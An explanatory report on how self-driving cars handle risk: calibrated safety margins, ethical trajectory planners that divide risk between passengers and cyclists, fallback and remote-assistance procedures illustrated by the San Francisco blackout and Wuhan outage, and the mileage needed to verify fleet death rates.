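Much of the planning research of 2025 and 2026 uses conformal prediction, which derives a safety margin from past errors without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve. Chang and Ahmed apply it to the path that the planner selects. For each of 150 recorded drives, they compared the clearance the software had predicted for its chosen path with the clearance it would have had, given the recorded movements of other road users. They used the 136th smallest of the 150 overestimates as a correction. On a new drive, the software subtracts this correction from its predicted clearance. If the new drive comes from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, the actual clearance has at least a 90 percent chance of matching or exceeding the corrected figure.

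The correction was 1.43 metres when the software used a single prediction of what others would do. It fell to 3 centimetres when the software used conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 10 or 30 percent of predicted clearances. This measure already allows for bad outcomes, so the software overestimated clearance less. In 150 further drives, the software could certify a clearance of zero or more for 87.3 percent of paths, up from 68.7 percent. The corrected figure held in 93 to 97 percent of those drives.

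The comparison counted people and vehicles that the prediction software had left out, so those omissions increased the correction. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the same danger with a monitor separate from the planner. The monitor gives a picture of the scene, with the candidate path drawn on it, to an AI model that interprets images and text. The model classifies the path as safe or unsafe, and calibration limits how often the monitor misses an unsafe one. This could help when an ordinary collision check fails because the software never detected a pedestrian, but only if the model notices the pedestrian.

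These guarantees are averages. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses past errors to tighten a planner's limits, and its stated probability covers the random choice of past cases as well as the new one. Suppose a correction fails in 4 percent of dry drives and 64 percent of wet ones, and one drive in ten is wet. The overall failure rate is 10 percent, as promised, but a cyclist who meets the vehicle in the rain faces the 64 percent rate. The correction can also vary by location. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately with the single prediction, it was 15 centimetres in Pittsburgh and 2.7 metres in Singapore, partly because a few large errors can dominate the result in a small sample.

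A guarantee for one moment also has to be extended to the whole path. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this by adding up the allowed failure rates of the steps, which again uses Boole's inequality. With 41 steps at 95 percent confidence each, the allowed failure rates add up to over 200 percent, so there is no guarantee for the path. Keeping the whole path at 95 percent requires about 99.9 percent confidence at each step.

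Replanning is also a problem here. Chang and Ahmed tested a simplified version in 50 simulated scenarios in which the car kept replanning. The simplified version kept the original planner's choice 93 percent of the time and left overall collisions unchanged. They claim no guarantee for this version because it checked the predicted clearance without subtracting any correction.

The largest gap is between a 10 percent failure rate and a budget of about one in a billion. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a failure here means a clearance smaller than promised, and a slight shortfall is usually harmless. But calibration alone could not close the gap. With 150 past drives, the lowest failure rate conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 151. To guarantee 1.1 in a billion, it would need about 900 million drives, all from the same conditions as the next one. For now, the method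 can catch common errors in a planner's forecasts, but evidence that deaths are as rare as the budget requires has to come from the fleet's own record (see "Checking that the vehicle keeps within the limit").

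## Dividing risk between passengers and other road users

A risk budget limits how much danger a manoeuvre may cause, but it doesn't determine who faces it. A car overtaking a cyclist could stay within the same budget whether it passes close to her or gives her more room and drives closer to something else. Engineers make this choice whenever they set a passing distance, a lane position or a speed, even when no crash is imminent.

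Suppose a stretch of the wet road has a concrete barrier instead of the oncoming lane, so that only the passenger and the cyclist are in danger. If the car passes 30 centimetres closer to the barrier, the cyclist is less likely to wobble into the car, but the passenger is more likely to hit the concrete if the car skids. Speed also affects the two differently. If the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, a car that passes her at 30 km/h instead of 40 has 44 percent less kinetic energy if it hits her. It also spends twice as long beside her, and the passenger arrives later.

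Google's 2014 patent describes a self-driving car that shifts away from a truck and towards a small car. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) points out that the patent also describes giving vulnerable road users more room. The same steering software could therefore protect either the passenger or the people outside. If a shift changes the risk of death by one in a billion each time the car passes another road user, that amounts to one expected death over a billion passes.

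### Four rules for one overtake

Suppose the engineers can choose between two paths past the cyclist. Path A runs closer to her and gives the passenger a 2-in-a-billion chance of death and the cyclist a 6-in-a-billion chance. Path B runs closer to the barrier and gives each of them a 5-in-a-billion chance.

| Rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total risk | 8 | 10 | A |
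| Protect the worst-off (minimise the highest individual risk) | 6 | 5 | B |
| Equalise (minimise the difference) | 4 | 0 | B |
| Cap each person's risk at 5.5 | cyclist over the cap | both under the cap | B |

Three of the four rules favour B, but B kills more people. In a billion passes, A kills an average of two passengers and six cyclists, while B kills five of each. Choosing B over A saves one cyclist but kills three more passengers.

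The case for minimising total risk is that it counts every life equally. Someone equally likely to be on the bicycle or in the car would face an average risk of 4 under A and 5 under B, and so would choose A in advance. But this gives someone who always cycles little reason to accept A. To choose B while still adding up risks, an engineer would have to weight the cyclist's risk more than three times as heavily as the passenger's. She could argue that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it while the cyclist never agreed to the danger, but it is hard to explain why that would justify a factor of three.

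Protecting the worst-off rests on the idea that the person in the most danger has the strongest claim to help. The passenger could object that B adds 3 to her risk and takes only 1 off the cyclist's. Her objection is weaker if we look at a year instead of a single pass. Suppose a passenger makes 500 such passes a year, and a regular cyclist is passed 5,000 times. Moving from A to B raises each passenger's yearly risk from 1 to 2.5 in a million and lowers each cyclist's from 30 to 25. Total risk still rises, because there are ten passengers for every cyclist, but each cyclist gains more than any one passenger loses.

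The yearly figures also pose a problem for equalising risk, which aims to ensure that nobody gains safety by leaving a larger share of the danger to someone else. B equalises the risk of a single pass, but the cyclist still faces ten times the passenger's risk over the year. Under equality alone, a path that gave both people a risk of 9 would also rank above A, even though it would be worse for both. Equalising risk therefore makes sense only in combination with another rule.

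A cap gives each person a claim that no amount of benefit to others can override. This resembles the right against risk that Hansson starts from, although he allows a fair and beneficial system to override it. The result depends entirely on where the cap is set. A cap of 6.5 would permit the car to take path A but wouldn't settle whether it should. A cap on each pass also doesn't limit the total risk from 5,000 passes.

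Regulators have another comparison available, which is how people drive now. The European expert group's rule that no category of road user may be worse off can favour either path:

- If human drivers give the passenger a risk of 4 and the cyclist 7, A improves matters for both, while B makes passengers worse off.
- If human drivers give the passenger 6 and the cyclist 5.5, B improves matters for both. A cuts the total from 11.5 to 8 but makes cyclists worse off.

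Koopman and Widen would count that last result against the car, because they list limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people as a separate criterion from reducing net risk.

### A planner that combines the rules

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes planning software, written by a team at the Technical University of Munich, that uses all four ideas at once. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023, and the code is open.

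The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The team used American crash data to estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle of impact and the area hit, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, sex and other personal characteristics. A person's risk on a path is the highest value it reaches, so a crash that spans several time steps counts only once.

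Next, the planner applies a cap, the "maximum acceptable risk", and chooses among the paths below it by weighing risk against progress and comfort. If no path below the cap is available, it may choose one above it, considering risk alone. In the paper's example, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the cap.

The risk part of the score combines four terms:

$$J = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i R_i + w_E\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2} + w_M\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i$$

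Here $n$ is the number of road users, $R_i$ is each one's risk, $H_i$ is the harm each could suffer, and the $w$s are weights. The planner prefers the path with the lowest score. The first term is the average risk, the second penalises differences between people, and the third penalises the worst harm that could happen to anyone. The last term discounts the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, where $r_i$ is their degree of responsibility. (The 2022 preprint leaves out the division by $n$ in the last term. Read literally, that could reward the car for endangering someone who was more than half responsible in a two-person encounter, which the team says it wants to rule out.)

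In the invented case, path A has an average risk of 4 and a difference in risk of 4, while path B has an average risk of 5 and a difference of 0. The worst harm is a death on either path, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With equal weights and nobody at fault, B is better because it has the lower total, 5 against 8. A is better only if the weight on average risk is more than four times the weight on equality.

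The third term ignores probability, so it is not the same as protecting the worst-off in the table, and it can overwhelm the other terms. Suppose one path could cause a harm of 0.9 and another 0.5, each with a chance of a few in a billion. With equal weights, the gap of 0.4 is about a hundred million times as large as any difference in risk. The exponent $\gamma$ shrinks the term, but it would have to be nearly 200 to reduce 0.9 to a billionth. The problem is less severe in scenarios built to be dangerous, where collisions are much more likely.

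#### Counting responsibility

Geisslinger and colleagues think it is fair to discount the risk to people who cause danger, and that doing so could discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars that they know will stop. The planner works out where each road user could legally be at each moment. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's legal area, the planner can assign responsibility to that person. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle according to its mass, which favours cyclists. It never discounts anyone's risk completely.

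A car would often lack the facts it needs for such a judgement. The team itself mentions that someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for her life. Children are a harder case. The child who ran out from behind the SUV in Santa Monica would probably count as having broken a rule, but most people would excuse her because of her age, which the planner ignores by design. A fair discount for responsibility therefore conflicts with the demand to treat people alike whatever their personal characteristics.

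#### The simulations

The team compared its ethical planner, which used equal weights, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. Some of the 2,000 simulated scenarios were recorded from real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. Because most risks were close to zero, the team looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

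Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one left the car's own risk about the same and significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a crash hurts them more. The planners differed less clearly in the harm from crashes that actually occurred, and for some of the people outside the car, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

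The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test. The simulations show that the software can shift risk away from cyclists, but not that the amount it shifts is fair, because that depends on the weights.

#### Do the principles conflict?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise their argument in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*: the planner takes some principles out of context, and these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

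The planner's principle of protecting the worst-off may be an example of the first problem. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for a society's basic institutions and was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life. It isn't obvious that the principle applies to a four-second manoeuvre, or to the worst conceivable injury instead of the worst-off person.

The second problem is also real, because minimising total risk and equalising risk already conflict over A and B. A defender can reply that the planner uses weights for this reason, and that people also balance conflicting principles. But the weights then largely determine the ethical decision, and none of the principles specifies how to set them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave both the weights and the cap open. They want social consensus to set these values and suggest that they might differ between countries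 or even individuals, though individual settings would bring back the problem of selfish owners.

### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that planners estimate risk only from the car's own point of view. An automated car that has just overtaken a slower one may have planned exactly how it will cut in and rated the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver, who had the car in her blind spot, doesn't know what it will do. A collision can also be much worse for one party than for the other. The paper claims that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. That seems too strong, since the planner's harm formulas depend on who is heavier and who is unprotected. However, it doesn't consider what others know about the car.

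To test whether this matters, the team built a planner that balances risk against keeping to a planned route and speed. They could give it any of three measures of risk:

- an egoistic cost, which counts the risk to the automated car as the car estimates it
- an altruistic cost, which counts the risk to the others, including their uncertainty about what the car will do
- a collective cost, which is the average of the two

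They ran it in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars waited. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the others could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed and took a larger gap further back.

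Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk cost for each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. It barely slowed the car, which covered only about 1 percent less distance on average at the T-junctions than it did under the egoistic setting. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put the car in much more danger than the collective setting did, without consistently making the others much safer.

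The simulated road users did not react to the car, whereas in real traffic a driver's uncertainty is dangerous mainly because she may brake or swerve when the car surprises her. The researchers also set the road users' uncertainty by hand at low, medium or high, because models of what other drivers expect from a car are still rudimentary. The reported reductions are therefore in an estimated cost that includes this assumed uncertainty, and the study doesn't show that fewer people would crash. Four in five scenarios were set at T-junctions, so the totals may also be a poor guide to overtaking a cyclist.

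A collective car can also divide risk unequally. Averaging the car's risk and the others' risk ranks paths in the same order as adding them, so in the invented case the collective car would take path A and leave the cyclist with three times the passenger's risk, while the altruistic car would take path B. The study's contribution to the rule of minimising total risk is a better idea of what the total should include.

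### How people judge uncertain choices

If social consensus is to set the weights, it helps to know what people think. In several experiments, researchers have asked people about choices with uncertain outcomes.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, a car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice could lead to a collision with someone. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the collision probabilities when they knew them, and varied less when they didn't. They seemed to regard staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected loss. In the second study, the car had hit somebody, and this lowered participants' opinion of braking in the lane less than their opinion of swerving.

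In Thoma's case of the stumbling person, people would keep the car in its lane, perhaps because they prefer this default and not because they are risk-averse.

Passing a cyclist has no such obvious default, because the car has to be somewhere in its lane. In three online studies, Krügel and Uhl (2022, *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*) found that participants wanted cars to balance how likely an accident was against how bad it would be, rather than simply make accidents as unlikely as possible, including when the car was only distributing minor risks.

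Krügel and Uhl made the choice more concrete in a 2024 experiment. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users, and each participant moved the car left or right in one of 29 situations. A smaller gap meant a higher chance of a collision, which would kill everyone involved. A collision was least likely when the car was in the middle.

Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two of the 99 possible steps for each extra passenger. They did nearly the same when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. A follow-up with 108 participants suggests that they understood this, since 92 percent correctly said that the middle was safest for the car. Earlier research on unavoidable crashes found that people approve of cars that sacrifice a passenger to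 save a larger number of pedestrians but would rather ride in one that always protects them. People may be more generous when the danger is small. But an imaginary risk is also easy to accept, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money if "their" car crashes.

Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could have been chance. Every collision was fatal, so they had no reason to give her extra space for being easier to injure. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, later compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. Cyclists got no more protection in any country than their greater vulnerability would explain.

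These findings count against a planner that only avoids collisions, but they don't settle the choice between A and B. Someone trying to minimise expected deaths would move away from the fuller car, and someone who wanted to protect whoever was in most danger might do the same. The experiments mostly varied how many people were at risk on each side, whereas the choice between A and B depends on how many extra deaths a fairer division is worth.

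People also disagree about whether such answers should guide the software at all. In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2024 article, Krügel (2024) reviews the objections that preferences can be racist or otherwise unethical, that most participants have little experience of automated cars, and that a survey collects choices without the arguments for them. He replies that road users should have a say in how cars distribute risk. Krügel and Uhl suggest that engineers could train driving software on the public's judgements, perhaps collected in a popular vote, so that cars follow principles that drivers forget in the heat of the moment.

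A vote would give cyclists little say. In the German sample, 78 percent of participants drove at least twice a week. They treated the cyclist about as well as a driver, but if they had favored drivers, software trained on their answers would have made cyclists bear the extra risk wherever it drove.

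## Going on, slowing down, stopping or asking for help

All the planners described so far choose between paths whose risks they can estimate. Suppose the cyclist has turned off, and the car comes round a bend on the wet road to find a van standing in its lane. The van may have broken down, or its driver may have stopped for a child crossing in front of it, hidden from the car. The car is not allowed to cross the solid line into the oncoming lane. It can detect exactly where the van is but not why it has stopped, so its estimate of the risk of going round could be badly wrong.

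The car can go on, slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Its engineers have to decide beforehand in what order it tries these and when it gives up on each.

### Who decides at each step

California's rules and the companies' accounts of their own systems suggest roughly this order:

| Step | What the car does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slows down and leaves more room while it gathers information | The software, within limits set by engineers |
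| 2 | Looks for another lane or route inside its permitted conditions | The software, using maps and road closures from the operator |
| 3 | Asks a remote assistant | The assistant advises, but the software can refuse |
| 4 | Seeks a minimal risk condition | The software, or an assistant who tells the car to stop |
| 5 | Waits for someone to move it | The operator's crew, or police and firefighters at the scene |

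Emergency officials can intervene at any step by ordering cars out of an area, and the operator can suspend the whole service.

Slowing down usually comes first because it has few drawbacks and leaves the other options open. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the sensors twice as long to scan the van before the car reaches it.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a driving system tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue driving. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The previous definition was a "low-risk operating condition", which a slowly moving car could arguably have met.

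Neither definition requires the car to leave the traffic lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition in J3016, the engineering standard that regulators borrow their terms from. Under the same standard, a car with level 4 automation can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while one with level 3 relies on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for advice by pausing in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

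The California definition also mentions only the risk of a crash. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station is unlikely to be hit, but someone may die because it delayed a fire engine.

### What remote assistants can do

California distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car information or advice, from remote drivers, who steer and brake it. Waymo's remote staff are assistants. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

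*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven American autonomous vehicle companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Only Tesla described letting its staff take over the driving, at up to 10 mph. Several companies said that a car that can't reach an assistant in time will seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road.

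Every company also claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the Waymo car that passed a loading school bus in Austin in January 2026 had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check whether advice would take it into an object that its sensors have detected, but when it asks a person what a scene means because it can't tell, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

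The senator's staff were also worried about signal delay. The average one-way delay ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's was 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 to those overseas. A car at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal if someone is steering it remotely. The delay hardly matters when a car has stopped behind a van and sent a question to an assistant, and the wait for an assistant to become free may be much longer.

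### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which added to the congestion.

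Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

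An example with invented figures shows how such a queue builds up. Suppose 800 cars share 40 assistants, and each answer takes a minute, so the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute. In the blackout each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, so requests start at 80 a minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still moving, because 400 cars make 40 requests a minute. The other 400 stand still, each waiting about ten minutes for its answer.

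Doubling the number of assistants or halving the number of questions would clear almost all of that queue. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has started to reduce the questions by telling its cars about power cuts, so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. The order of the answers matters too. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering a car in the middle of a jam helps little if the one at the front is still waiting.

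Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because each car followed a cautious rule that would have worked if few others had needed an answer at the same time. Only the operator could see the length of the queue. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the company didn't pause the service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That was a reasonable aim for each trip, but every car still on the road could add another request to the queue.

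Meanwhile, city officials called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. California's new rules require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds and to give first responders access to a manual override, according to the California DMV.

### Wuhan and the Cruise crash

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure". Police recorded no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the cars from behind.

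*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

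Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the fault was probably in the link between the cars and Baidu's control system, not in the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that the fault triggered a "safe stop" whose designers may not have planned for many cars stopping at once. If so, the stop itself was an error repeated across the whole fleet. A car that loses its link can often still detect the road with its own sensors, so it could pull over to the roadside, as Zhu said it ideally should.

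Driving on can also be a mistake. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Legal Reader, the car ran over her, failed to detect that she was trapped underneath, and determined that it was safe to continue. It dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped. Cruise was later fined $500,000 for omitting the dragging from its incident report.

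After a minor collision between two cars, clearing the lane is usually the safer choice. But a human driver who felt her car go over someone would stay where she was and get out to look. A driving system that can't check under the car needs a rule that keeps it still after any impact that might have involved a person, until somebody has checked.

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers of driverless systems about these conflicts (NHTSA, 2026). It said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases", and asked to hear the developers' solutions by the end of the month.

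The letter covers both cars that drive into a fire scene instead of stopping and cars that fail to get out of an ambulance's way. Simply making the cars more cautious might fix the first fault but make the second worse. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, the police moved it without much delay because they had been trained to do so, but this took officers away from the emergency.

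### When to wait for an answer

A car should ask for help when the expected harm that the answer avoids is greater than the harm caused by waiting for it. Let $H_{\text{alone}}$ be the expected harm of the best option without help and $H_{\text{answer}}$ the expected harm once the car has an answer. If $w$ is the harm caused by each minute of waiting and $t$ is the expected wait in minutes, the car should ask if:

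$$H_{\text{alone}} - H_{\text{answer}} > w\,t$$

The figures here for the van on the wet road are invented, and each risk is given as the chances per billion of a death. There is a 90 percent chance that the van has broken down, in which case going round it carries a risk of 5, and a 10 percent chance that it has stopped for a child, in which case the risk is 1,000. Waiting in the lane carries a risk of 20 a minute, mainly because someone may come round the bend and hit the car from behind.

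- Going round without help has an expected harm of $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 104.5$. Staying put without asking would be far worse, since a broken-down van could be there for an hour.
- With a correct answer, the car goes round if the van has broken down and otherwise waits two more minutes for the child to cross. The expected harm is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 40 = 8.5$.

An answer avoids an expected loss of 96, and each minute of waiting adds a loss of 20, so the answer is worth waiting up to 4.8 minutes for. If assistants usually reply within 30 seconds, the wait adds 10 and the car should clearly ask. In the blackout queue, a ten-minute wait would add 200, so going round without help would be safer than waiting in the lane.

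The car may have a better place to wait, though. Suppose it can pull onto the verge at a risk of 15 and stand there for 1 a minute. Ten minutes then cost 25 instead of 200, and the total with the answer is about 34, a third of the risk of going round unaided. Pulling over first pays off for any wait longer than about 47 seconds. The operator should therefore tell each car how long the queue is before the car chooses where to stop. (Software agents that ask a user to approve a purchase face a milder version of this choice, which "Delegating risky choices to software agents" covers.)

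This assumes the assistant is right. She looks through the same cameras as the car, so she may miss the same things. If she misses the child half the time and so tells the car to go, the expected harm after her answer rises to 56.5. Her answer then reduces expected harm by only 48, and the longest worthwhile wait in the lane halves to 2.4 minutes.

The figure of 20 a minute also leaves out people further away. In San Francisco, at least three of the 1,593 stoppages, about one in 530, hindered emergency crews. If each of those raised somebody's chance of dying by just 1 in 1,000, an average stoppage that night carried a risk of about 1,900 per billion from this cause alone, 18 times the risk of going round the van unaided. The car's sensors cannot measure that danger, because the patient may be a mile away. The operator has to include it in the calculation, for example by sending all its cars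 a higher figure for the harm done by waiting during a blackout.

The same rule can justify a long wait. Suppose a car has hit something and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a person is underneath, and that moving would kill her half the time. Moving then carries a 500-in-a-billion risk of killing someone, which justifies standing in the lane for up to 25 minutes until somebody has looked. After a known collision with a pedestrian, the chance that she is under the car is thousands of times higher, which makes the case for staying still much stronger.

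### Braking for nothing

Workplace safety records show some of the harm that excess caution causes. TechCrunch found more than 20 reported injuries involving Waymo and Zoox test vehicles, many from hard braking or other sudden movements, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes 11 injuries reported in 2025 by Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking abruptly for debris that didn't exist and stopping suddenly when the driving system shut itself down.

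Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. The records don't show how common such injuries are, because they cover employees but not passengers, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that narrow reporting rules leave them incomplete. It also mentions research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless roadside objects.

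Cars can make many needless stops without braking too readily. Suppose an object ahead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a child, and hitting her would kill her one time in ten. Driving on then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death. If braking hard carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal rear-end crash, the car should brake, even though 999 of every 1,000 such stops will prove needless.

If a motorcyclist is close behind and hard braking has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing him, braking hard is twice as dangerous as driving on. The car should then look for a safer option, such as braking more gently or steering round the object. The right threshold therefore depends on who is behind the car as well as on what is in front of it. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly, according to Fortune (2024).

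These injuries also have to be weighed against the rest of Waymo's record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* concludes that Waymo's own mistakes were "almost always mistakes of excessive caution", such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. If that is roughly right, the cars' caution could cause many of their remaining crashes without making them more dangerous overall than human drivers. Waymo could still prevent some of those crashes.

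Caution can also stop a robot altogether. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". In a dense enough crowd, a robot that predicts each person's movements separately finds every path too dangerous, so it stands still or makes pointless detours. If 60 people are nearby and each has an independent 5 percent chance of stepping into a given path, the chance that somebody blocks it is about 95 percent, and the other paths look no safer.

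A tightly packed crowd may leave a robot no gap even if it predicts everyone's path perfectly, so better predictions of each person don't solve the problem. People get through crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the robot's movements and the people's together, so that the robot's plan can assume some cooperation. A car that edges into a busy junction relies on the same cooperation. But it could learn to push in because pedestrians always give way, which would conflict with the rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that a driver may accept right of way but not take it.

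### Crossing the solid line

Suppose the assistant confirms that the van has broken down. Going round it now carries a risk of 5, and waiting in the lane adds a risk of 20 a minute. Waiting for more than 15 seconds is therefore more dangerous than crossing the solid line to pass the van.

The European expert group's distinction between breaking a traffic rule for safety and for comfort is hard to apply here. Any delay in a live lane carries some risk, so a company could describe almost every manoeuvre made to save time as a safety measure. An exception needs conditions that an investigator can check afterwards. For instance, the obstruction must have stood still for a set time, the car's sensors must reach far enough along the oncoming lane to meet the head-on distance formula, and the car must return to its own lane at once. The exception should never cover passing a school bus with its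 stop sign out, because the bus has stopped for children whom the car may not detect.

Different people should control different parts of the decision:

- The legislature or regulator decides which rules a car may break and under what conditions, because the risk falls on bystanders.
- Engineers turn those conditions into distances and times, and the car checks them.
- The remote assistant confirms facts, such as whether the van has broken down, but cannot invent a new exception. With hundreds of cars in the queue, she would have a strong reason to approve whatever cleared it fastest.
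- A police officer at the scene can override the normal rules, for example by waving the car through a red light.

Streetsblog's contributor also wants a plain-language "safety contract" that explains how robotaxis behave around emergency crews and blocked lanes. That would let other drivers know when a robotaxi might cross the line towards them.

California already gives officials a power of this kind. In an emergency, the highway patrol, the state transport department or local authorities can set up a temporary route that some large trucks could not otherwise legally use. But California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that such a route may lie outside the conditions an automated truck is designed for, and that the truck may then have to seek a minimal risk condition. Someone therefore has to plan where the truck will stop, or it may block traffic behind it on the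 detour.

Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who thinks the car was wrong to cross the line has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. In the van example, a good response would include the car's record of how long it waited, how far it could see, and what the assistant told it.

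## Checking that the vehicle keeps within the limit

A limit on deaths is harder to check than a traffic rule. An investigator can find out whether a car crossed a line illegally by comparing its log with the traffic rules. But a limit on deaths applies to the whole fleet's driving, and almost every trip ends without a death whether or not the fleet keeps within the limit. The regulator therefore needs data from a very large number of miles to test compliance, whatever the limit.

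### What miles without a death can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven $N$ miles without a death. If its true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile and the deaths are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda N}$. Statisticians usually rule out any rate so high that this chance would be below 5 percent:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

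To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 mph would need more than eleven years to do this. The limit in the earlier example, one death per 300 million miles, is three times as strict, so it requires three times as many miles.

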